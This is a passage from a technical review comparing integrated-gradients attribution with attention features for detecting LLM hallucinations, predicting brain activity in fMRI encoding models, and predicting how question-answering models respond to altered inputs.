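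The penalty therefore improved good translations almost as much as bad ones, which suggests that it did more than suppress hallucinations. It used only one gradient, taken at the input, because full IG would have required too much computation during training. The improvement supports gradient-based attribution in general, but it is not evidence that full IG is better than a single gradient.

Tang and colleagues did not test attention features in either the detector or the penalty. The translation model is a transformer, so its attention to the source sentence might have provided the same signal with less computation.

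### Deciding when to look something up

In *DioR*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used IG to decide whether a model should search for documents before answering a question. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 5,201 questions based on Wikipedia, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained a recurrent network to predict the label from the entropy of the question's IG scores. If the network predicts that the answer will be wrong, the system searches first. Tokens with above-average IG scores become candidate search terms. A second detector, which does not use IG, checks for errors while the model writes.

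Removing the IG detector lowered the share of exactly correct answers on all four of the main datasets:

| Dataset | Full system | Without the IG detector | Without the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.6% | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| HotpotQA | 27.4% | 26.6% | 22.3% |
| IIRC | 20.1% | 19.1% | 16.9% |
| StrategyQA | 65.9% | 65.2% | 64.6% |

The IG detector improves the result by about one percentage point or less, while the second detector improves it by 1.3 to 5.1 points. Each dataset has about 1,000 questions, so a share of 26% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing two versions on the same questions is more precise than this standard error suggests, and all four differences have the same sign, but chance could still explain much of the IG detector's small gain.

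Guo and colleagues report no AUROC for the IG detector. They plot the entropies for right and wrong answers and describe a "subtle difference" between them. Their printed training procedure gives the network the model's answer and the reference answer along with the entropy, but the formula for using the detector contains only the entropy. The two answers are enough to work out the label, so if the code followed the printed procedure, the network could have learned to compare them instead of using IG.

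The study compares IG with attention only by comparing whole systems. DRAGIN, an earlier system that uses attention to decide when and what to search for, got 23.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 21.9% on HotpotQA. DioR scored higher, but it also chooses search terms differently, retrieves documents in stages and splits them into shorter pieces, so the gap doesn't show that IG is a better trigger than attention. Putting attention entropy into the same detector would have tested that.

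Other detectors use related scores. *LRP4RAG* (2024) applies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backward through the network, to answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. It adds up the scores of each word's tokens, resizes the sequence of word scores to a fixed length, and gives it to a classifier such as a random forest. *Grad Detect* (2026) takes gradients layer by layer in eleven models and finds more than 97% of the useful signal in the last five layers. It improves on detectors based on the model's confidence by 3 to 8 percentage points, which shows that gradients contain information the output probabilities don't. Attention might contain that information too.

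*CrossHallu* (2026) reports that gradient features behave differently across models and datasets, and that the largest gradient usually separates true from false answers better than the smallest. A detector with gradient features may therefore need retraining for each model. *HaluNet* (2025) instead uses IG to show which tokens raised its detector's estimate of risk. The detector itself works from probabilities, entropies and internal vectors.

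### How far attention alone has come

Attention-based detectors have improved since the test by Snyder and colleagues, which used only one layer and one position. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) base their detector on a few heads that normally attend strongly to the previous token but attend to it less when the model writes something false. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that Henry VIII holds a falcon in his portrait, when he holds gloves and a dagger, and one head's attention to the previous token fell sharply at "falcon". Averaging over all heads hides most of this signal.

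Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the previous token. It then computes a confidence for each token i:

cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token, aᵢ is the attention weight from that token to the one before, and α balances the two parts. Suppose α is 0.2, the previous token's confidence is 0.9 and the current token's probability is 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.6, the current token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.43 = 0.59. If the weight falls to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.16 + 0.07 = 0.23, even though the token's probability is the same. RAUQ averages the logarithms of these confidences over the answer and reports the score from the most uncertain of the middle layers.

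The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks how much the average answer quality rises as the most uncertain answers are discarded. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding in a perfect order scores 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over twelve datasets, compared with 0.370 for perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities. RAUQ added about a hundredth of a second to a calculation of 1.16 seconds. Its advantage over perplexity is smaller when measured by AUROC, with 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity, averaged over four models and three kinds of task.

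RAUQ needs no labelled examples. Detectors that train on labelled examples do better if the test questions resemble the training data, and much worse if they don't. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared them on ten datasets, first training on the same dataset as the test and then on all the others:

| Detector | Signal | PRR, same dataset | PRR, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention and probabilities | 0.538 | 0.220 |
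| Sheeps | Internal vectors | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| RAUQ | Attention and probabilities | 0.432 | 0.432 |

A trained IG detector could have the same weakness. The entropy of IG scores changed direction between TriviaQA and the T-REx topics, so a detector that learned the pattern from one would make systematic mistakes on the other.

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, tried to find the exact words that are hallucinated. For every head in every layer, they measured how much attention a token receives, how evenly that attention is spread over the tokens it comes from, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. A small transformer turned these numbers into a label for each token. They tested it on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 responses in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The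 F1 scores, in percent, with attention from Llama-3-8B are:

| Detector | Questions | Text from data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Attention weights × vector size | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to mark hallucinations | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, windows of 8 tokens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Raw attention beat a fine-tuned language model on two of the three tasks, even though the attention came from Llama-3-8B processing the finished responses rather than from the models that generated them.

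Including the size of the vectors makes attention weights a better measure of contribution, but it hardly changed the detector's results (second row of the table). So a better measure of contribution doesn't always make a better feature for the detector. IG might still improve the results, because it corrects for more than vector size.

A trained detector may be able to infer some of the information missing from attention weights. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector around attention sinks, tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention. It receives only attention weights, yet it relies most on sinks with large value vectors. Binkowski and colleagues also show mathematically that earlier attention detectors implicitly depend on these sinks.

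Researchers have found other useful summaries of attention. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts whether an answer is right from the entropy of each head, averaged separately over the question, the reasoning and the answer. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) treats tokens as points in a network, linked by attention, and measures how closely the response is tied to the prompt. Many of the heads it selects specialise in copying tokens from earlier in the text. These methods are stronger attention baselines for comparison with IG than the single layer that Snyder and colleagues used.

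Attention features also fail in some cases. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the share of attention that goes to earlier tokens. This share was lower for hallucinated text in news summaries, but it did not separate hallucinated answers from the others in HaluEval. Attention entropy was higher for hallucinated text in both datasets, more clearly in HaluEval. Answer length may explain much of the entropy difference in HaluEval, since Volodichev and colleagues found that length is almost enough to predict the label there.

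How well a detection method works also depends on the type of error. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, distinguish answers that contradict the text in the prompt from answers that reveal a gap in what the model learned. In their tests on six models, averaging attention over the prompt's tokens worked better for the first type. Semantic entropy detected the second type but generally failed on the first. All the errors in the study by Snyder and colleagues come from gaps in knowledge. Errors about a supplied text would be a fairer test for IG, because the evidence the model should have used is in its input.

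### Replacing attention with IG

In the newest direct comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced RAUQ's attention weights with IG scores and left the rest of the method unchanged, to see whether it could work on models without ordinary attention. They computed the scores for the layer that combines the outputs of the attention heads, then split them into one part per head. The table gives the PRR on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is for RAUQ without the attention term, where the previous token's confidence carries over in full to each token.

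| Dataset | Attention | IG | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (translation) | 0.394 | 0.389 | 0.238 |
| WMT19 (translation) | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.313 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.364 | 0.362 | 0.224 |
| CoQA | 0.265 | 0.264 | 0.267 |
| SciQ | 0.506 | 0.489 | 0.273 |
| TriviaQA | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.514 |
| MMLU | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| Average | 0.444 | 0.440 | 0.329 |

The version with IG performs nearly as well as the version with attention on every dataset, and it keeps almost all of the improvement over the version with neither. IG did far better here than in the test by Snyder and colleagues, which used scores for the question's tokens rather than scores inside the network. The IG version also improves on perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities and averages 0.377 on the same datasets.

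Part of that improvement may come from how the weight aᵢ in RAUQ's formula limits the confidence carried over from one token to the next, regardless of which tokens matter. A fixed weight, such as 0.5, might capture some of the gain, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test one. They also did not report how closely the IG scores follow the attention weights. If the two are nearly identical, the similar results are unsurprising, and using both would add almost nothing. If they differ, each could be correcting errors the other makes, and a detector that uses both might do better.

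*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) describes a hallucination detector for answers that a model draws from a database of linked facts. When scores from the model's hidden layers replaced the attention scores, the detector did only slightly better than with random numbers and much worse than with attention. But the test kept the feature weights unchanged, which may have favoured the attention scores.

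RAUQ with IG is most useful where attention weights are missing. The recurrent layers of a hybrid model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro have no attention weights, but an analyst can still compute gradients through them. The extra passes for IG would take far longer than the hundredth of a second that attention adds, and Vazhentsev and colleagues tested IG as a replacement for attention only on an ordinary transformer.

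## Do the features help predict brain activity or model behaviour?

Attribution features can predict brain activity in people listening to stories, and in auditory regions they did so better than attention features. Integrated gradients (IG) was weaker there than two simpler gradient methods. IG scores also help somewhat in predicting whether a question-answering model will change its answer when its text changes. None of these experiments combined attention weights and attribution scores in one predictor, so the results show whether attribution features work alone or beat attention, but not whether they add to it.

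### From text to brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Active tissue draws in more oxygenated blood after a delay of several seconds. An encoding model predicts each voxel's signal from features of the text that a person reads or hears. The features can be as simple as the number of words per second or can come from a language model that processes the same text.

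Most encoding models use ridge regression. For one voxel, it finds the weights w that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − w · xₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yₜ is the voxel's signal in scan t, xₜ is the list of features for that moment, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits overfitting, which is a serious risk because there are often more features than scans. Researchers then predict the signal for a part of the story left out of the fitting, and report its correlation with the measured signal. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, for example, fits a separate regression for every voxel of each of 304 listeners.

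Even a perfect model of the text could not reach a correlation of 1, because the scans are noisy and people respond differently. Researchers often estimate a ceiling from how closely one person's signal follows the average of the group. If the ceiling is 0.2, a raw correlation of 0.06 is 30% of the ceiling.

The choice of test data can distort these scores. Brain signals change slowly, so each scan resembles its neighbours whatever the person is hearing. If the test scans are scattered among the training scans, features can score well just by being similar at neighbouring moments. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) tested artificial features with only this property. In all three datasets, these features predicted brain responses on scattered test data about as well as the internal vectors of GPT-2 XL, or better. When whole passages,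 sentences or stories were held out for testing instead, the artificial features scored zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed well above zero.

Hadidi and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-2 XL's success on the scattered data the artificial features could explain. They used variance partitioning, which compares regressions with and without a set of features. If R² is the share of the signal's variance that a regression explains on held-out data, the unique contribution of features B beyond features A is

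R²(A and B) − R²(A)

Suppose A explains 6% of the variance, B explains 5%, and both together explain 8%. Then B explains 2% that A does not, A explains 3% that B does not, and the remaining 3% is shared. In the tests by Hadidi and colleagues, the artificial features accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one dataset, more than half in another and nearly all in the third.

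With attention weights as A and IG scores as B, this calculation would measure added information directly.

### Attribution and attention tested separately

In 2022, two groups tested the two kinds of feature on different data. Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (*Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*) used gradient × input to score how much each earlier word in a 12-minute story contributed to an Italian GPT-2's prediction of the next word. They compared 27 listeners' brain activity during the story with their activity during the same recording played backwards, which has similar sounds but no meaning. The scores explained activity in the left superior and middle temporal gyri, but only when the model received longer stretches of the story.

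Surprisal, a simpler feature, explained brain activity more widely. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, and it explained activity on both sides of the brain at every context length from 15 to 90 seconds. Russo and colleagues analysed surprisal and the attribution scores in separate regressions, so their results don't show whether attribution explains any activity that surprisal doesn't.

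In *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022) used the attention weights of BERT and GPT-2 to predict the brain activity of people reading English stories. The weights predicted responses in much of the frontal and temporal cortex. According to a poster by Lamarre and colleagues, which describes six readers, attention weights predicted responses better than context-free word vectors in most of these areas, and better than the vectors the models compute from the surrounding text in parts of them. The regressions included basic sensory features, so the weights were not just a proxy for them. Weights from the middle layers gave the best predictions.

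An attention weight measures how much one position draws on another, but not what information it receives. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* instead predicts brain activity from the attention heads' output vectors, because these contain the information each word takes from its context. Lamarre and colleagues' result is therefore more surprising, and it makes attention weights a hard baseline for attribution features to beat.

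### The direct comparison

In a study first posted in 2025 and later revised, Rahimi and colleagues compared attribution and attention features on the same listeners. They used 150 recordings of people hearing stories and computed the features with GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. For the attribution features, they slid a ten-word window along each story. At each step, an attribution method scored the ten words for their effect on the model's logit for the next word in the story. Each word passed through all ten positions in the window, so it received ten scores.

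For GPT-2, each word had 1,584 attention features. The scanner took an image every 1.5 seconds. For each image, Rahimi and colleagues added up the features of the words heard in that time and joined them to the features for the five previous images, to allow for the delay in blood flow. This gave each image 60 attribution inputs and 9,504 attention inputs, while a seven-minute story yields only 282 images. They therefore reduced the attention features to 20 principal components, the combinations of features that vary most.

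Two attribution methods, gradient × input and the norm of the plain gradient, predicted activity in auditory cortex significantly better than either attention or the models' internal activations. Activations did better in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, regions that combine meaning across words. The advantage in auditory cortex remained when the researchers reduced the activations to 20 components too, so having fewer inputs does not fully explain it.

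IG scored below both simpler gradient methods. This doesn't show that IG describes the language model less faithfully, since the brain may track something other than each word's contribution to the prediction. The gradient's norm, for instance, measures only how sensitive the prediction is to each word. Rahimi and colleagues used the default IG baseline in Captum's tool for language models. They did not test sequential IG but suggest it for future work.

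The comparison may be unfair to attention. Principal components preserve whatever varies most, which may not be what the brain responds to. If the steps ran in the order described, the regression also received 60 attribution inputs but only 20 attention inputs. Reducing the activations in the same way lowered their scores slightly. Attention weights did well in the study by Lamarre and colleagues, so a better summary of them might narrow the gap.

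The features also contain information about speech that the listener hasn't heard yet. A word's ten scores include its importance for predicting words up to nine positions later, but the regression assigns all ten to the moment when the listener hears the word. One of the stories has 957 words in about seven minutes, so nine words take about four seconds. The activations of these models lack this information because they depend only on the text so far. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a confound. Using only the scores from windows that had already ended would remove the information about later words, but would discard most of each word's ten values.

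They did use variance partitioning, but to compare the attribution features with acoustic features, namely the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands, its overall loudness, and the number of words per scan. The attribution features explained significant additional variance in auditory cortex and in some higher regions, so they aren't merely a substitute for sound or speaking rate.

The researchers did not repeat this analysis with attention features as the comparison, so the study doesn't show how much attribution adds to attention. They had already computed both kinds of feature, so they could find out with one more set of regressions.

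### Which layers match which regions?

Rahimi and colleagues also used conductance, the part of the IG scores that flows through a given layer, to ask which layers best predict each region. In auditory regions, early layers, such as layers 1 to 3 of GPT-2, best predicted many voxels. In higher-level language regions, both early and late layers predicted activity well. The last layer predicted a large share of voxels everywhere, including auditory cortex.

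The last layer's success has a mundane explanation. Its conductance falls almost entirely on the most recent word in the window, whatever that word is. A word's ten scores are therefore close to 1 when it is the latest word and 0 in the other nine positions:

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

If a listener hears four words during one scan, adding up their features gives nine zeros and a 4, which is just a word count. A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, and no later attention layer can bring in information from other positions, so this concentration in one entry may reflect the architecture more than anything the model has learned.

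Hadidi and colleagues found that word rate and position in the text were competitive with trained language models at predicting brain activity on three datasets, and fully accounted for the success of untrained models. Rahimi and colleagues controlled for word rate when they tested attribution for the whole model, but not when they tested separate layers. If their map shows that the last layer best predicts a region's activity, the reason may be only that activity there follows the pace of speech.

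Layers that mattered more to a model's own predictions tended to be preferred by more voxels, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.91 for the three models. The first and last three layers account for some of this correlation. Without them, it fell to 0.57 for Llama 2 and to 0.45 for Phi-2, where it was no longer statistically significant.

Early layers were more sensitive to word type, giving nouns and other content words higher scores than words like "of". This might explain why they match auditory regions well, since those regions follow rapid changes in speech. But Rahimi and colleagues found no consistent relationship across the three models between a layer's sensitivity to word type and how well it matches a region, so they leave the question open for two of the models.

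### Explaining the brain prediction itself

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, predict brain activity from a language model's internal vectors, then use IG to find which words the prediction depends on. Attribution here is a result of the analysis, not an input to the regression.

The main data are fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, one word every half second. The calculation has four steps:

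1. Give the language model the preceding text, up to 640 words for each word, and take the vectors from one of its layers.
2. Use a trained ridge regression to turn these vectors into predicted voxel signals.
3. Compute the mean squared error between the predicted and measured signals.
4. Apply IG to this error, with a baseline of zeros and 20 steps, and sum the scores for each word.

The score measures how much a word changes the accuracy of the brain prediction. Proietti and colleagues compared these scores with IG scores for predicting the next word in the same text. For each task, they took the smallest set of words that made up a given share of the total score. They then divided the number of words that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. Two sets of ten words with three in common would have an overlap of 3/17, or about 0.18.

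For the words making up the top 10% of the score, the overlap was only 0.1 to 0.2, though still above chance. Next-word prediction relied more on grammatical cues, while brain prediction relied more on meaning and on story elements such as characters and actions. In the sets covering 60% of the total score, brain prediction used about 28% of the semantic features in the text and next-word prediction about 13%, partly because brain prediction spreads its scores over more words.

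This suggests a possible weakness in Rahimi and colleagues' features. The features score each word by its importance for predicting the next word, and many of the words that matter for predicting brain activity may get low scores. Scores for a different output might make better features, but neither study tested this.

Proietti and colleagues checked their scores by replacing the highest-scoring words with random words of the same part of speech. For next-word prediction, this greatly increased the model's error, while replacing randomly chosen words hardly did. For brain prediction, replacing randomly chosen words was also very damaging, and replacing the top words did at least as much harm. The contrast was much weaker, so there is less evidence that IG had found the words that matter most for the brain.

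Some of the patterns also depended on the method. With Llama 3.2 1B, the importance scores peaked at several separate distances from the end of the text. The peaks appeared with both IG and gradient × input, but disappeared when the researchers averaged IG over noisy copies of the input, shortened the context or used different stories. A regression given these scores as features could learn such a pattern from one text and fail on another.

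The broad findings were the same for the transformers, Mamba (which has no attention) and Zamba2 (which combines Mamba's recurrent layers with a few attention layers). Researchers could therefore use IG to compare all these models in the same way, which isn't possible with attention weights.

### Predicting how a model will answer

A more practical test of attribution is whether it predicts what the language model itself will do. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) asked whether the attribution scores for one text predict how a question-answering model will respond to altered versions of it.

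In one example, the model correctly answered yes when asked whether two films were both documentaries. It still answered yes when the researchers replaced "documentary" with "romance" in either or both of the films' descriptions. IG had given high scores to "documentary" in both descriptions, which would suggest to a user that the model compares the two words.

They built three tests for RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT:

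- Comparison questions: 50 yes/no questions, each with four versions of the text that change the properties being compared. The predictor is the total score of the words for those properties. A high score should mean that changing them changes the answer.
- Two-step questions: 50 questions such as what honour the father of a certain footballer received. For each one, the researchers wrote two misleading sentences that fit the main part of the question but concern another person. The predictor is the share of the question's score that goes to its main part. A high share suggests that the model ignores the rest and is easy to mislead.
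- Adversarial questions: 276 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, with misleading sentences from earlier research. The predictor is the score of the names and numbers in the question. A model that uses them should be harder to fool.

In each case, Ye and colleagues computed the scores on the original text only. The AUROCs for predicting whether the model's answer would change were:

| Method | Comparison | Two-step | Adversarial |
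|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.498 | 0.659 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.736 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| SHAP | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.683 |
| IG on words | 0.752 | 0.779 | 0.611 |
| DiffMask (learns which words to remove) | 0.602 | 0.623 | 0.536 |
| Archipelago (scores pairs of words) | 0.532 | 0.575 | 0.562 |
| IG on attention weights, all layers together | 0.636 | 0.791 | 0.725 |
| IG on attention weights, one layer at a time | 0.879 | 0.817 | 0.721 |

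IG on words did better than the model's confidence in all three tests, though only by 0.03 on the adversarial questions. It was the best of the word-scoring methods on the first two tests, but with 50 questions, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07, so IG's lead over LIME and SHAP could be due to chance.

The last two rows use Hao and colleagues' self-attention attribution, which raises the attention weights from zero. Ye and colleagues argue that raising the weights in every layer at once distorts the scores, because weights in higher layers normally depend on the lower ones. Changing one layer at a time and letting the model compute the others increased the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.879 on the comparison questions but made little difference on the other two tests.

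Ye and colleagues conclude that scoring pairs of words suits reading comprehension better than scoring single words, because the model has to connect the question with the text. That may be true, but Archipelago also scores pairs and did worse in every test than IG applied to single words. Another possible explanation is that attention weights contain useful information about which parts of the text the model connects. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Ye and colleagues did not test raw attention weights. On the comparison questions, the gradients would have added little if raw weights scored 0.85, but a great deal if they scored 0.6.

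The baseline may explain some of IG's mistakes. IG typically compares a word with a mask or padding token, while the test replaces "documentary" with "romance". A model's output might change when the word is blanked out but not when another genre replaces it. A high IG score would then be correct relative to the baseline, even though the test counts it as a mistake.

When the words to change are already known, running the model on the altered text, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is simpler than using attribution. The documentary example needs only three more forward passes. Attribution would be more useful for finding changes that nobody had thought to try, but in this study people chose the relevant words by hand or by a fixed rule before looking at the scores.

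None of the methods could predict the effects of some changes, such as reordering the paragraphs. This often changed RoBERTa's answer, probably because the model was more likely to choose answers in certain positions. The scores measure how much each word contributed in its original position, not what would happen if it moved.

### Explanations in words

More recent research usually tests the explanations a language model writes of its own behaviour. The measure is most often counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on altered inputs. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that such explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

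These studies often compare predictions made with and without an explanation, and research on attribution features lacks this kind of comparison. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanation, so the difference measures what the explanation adds. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as observers and compared their predictions from a transcript alone with their predictions from the transcript and an explanation. Explanations from the original versions of two Qwen models gave no improvement. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

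*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same test to attributions by turning them into written explanations. A language model judge predicts how another model will answer an altered question about a text. Among attribution-based explanations, those that named the most influential sentence improved the judge's predictions most. Combining influential sentences with influential tokens gave a less clear signal. Scores for whole sentences may therefore be more useful than the token scores that most studies of IG report, at least when the reader is another language model.
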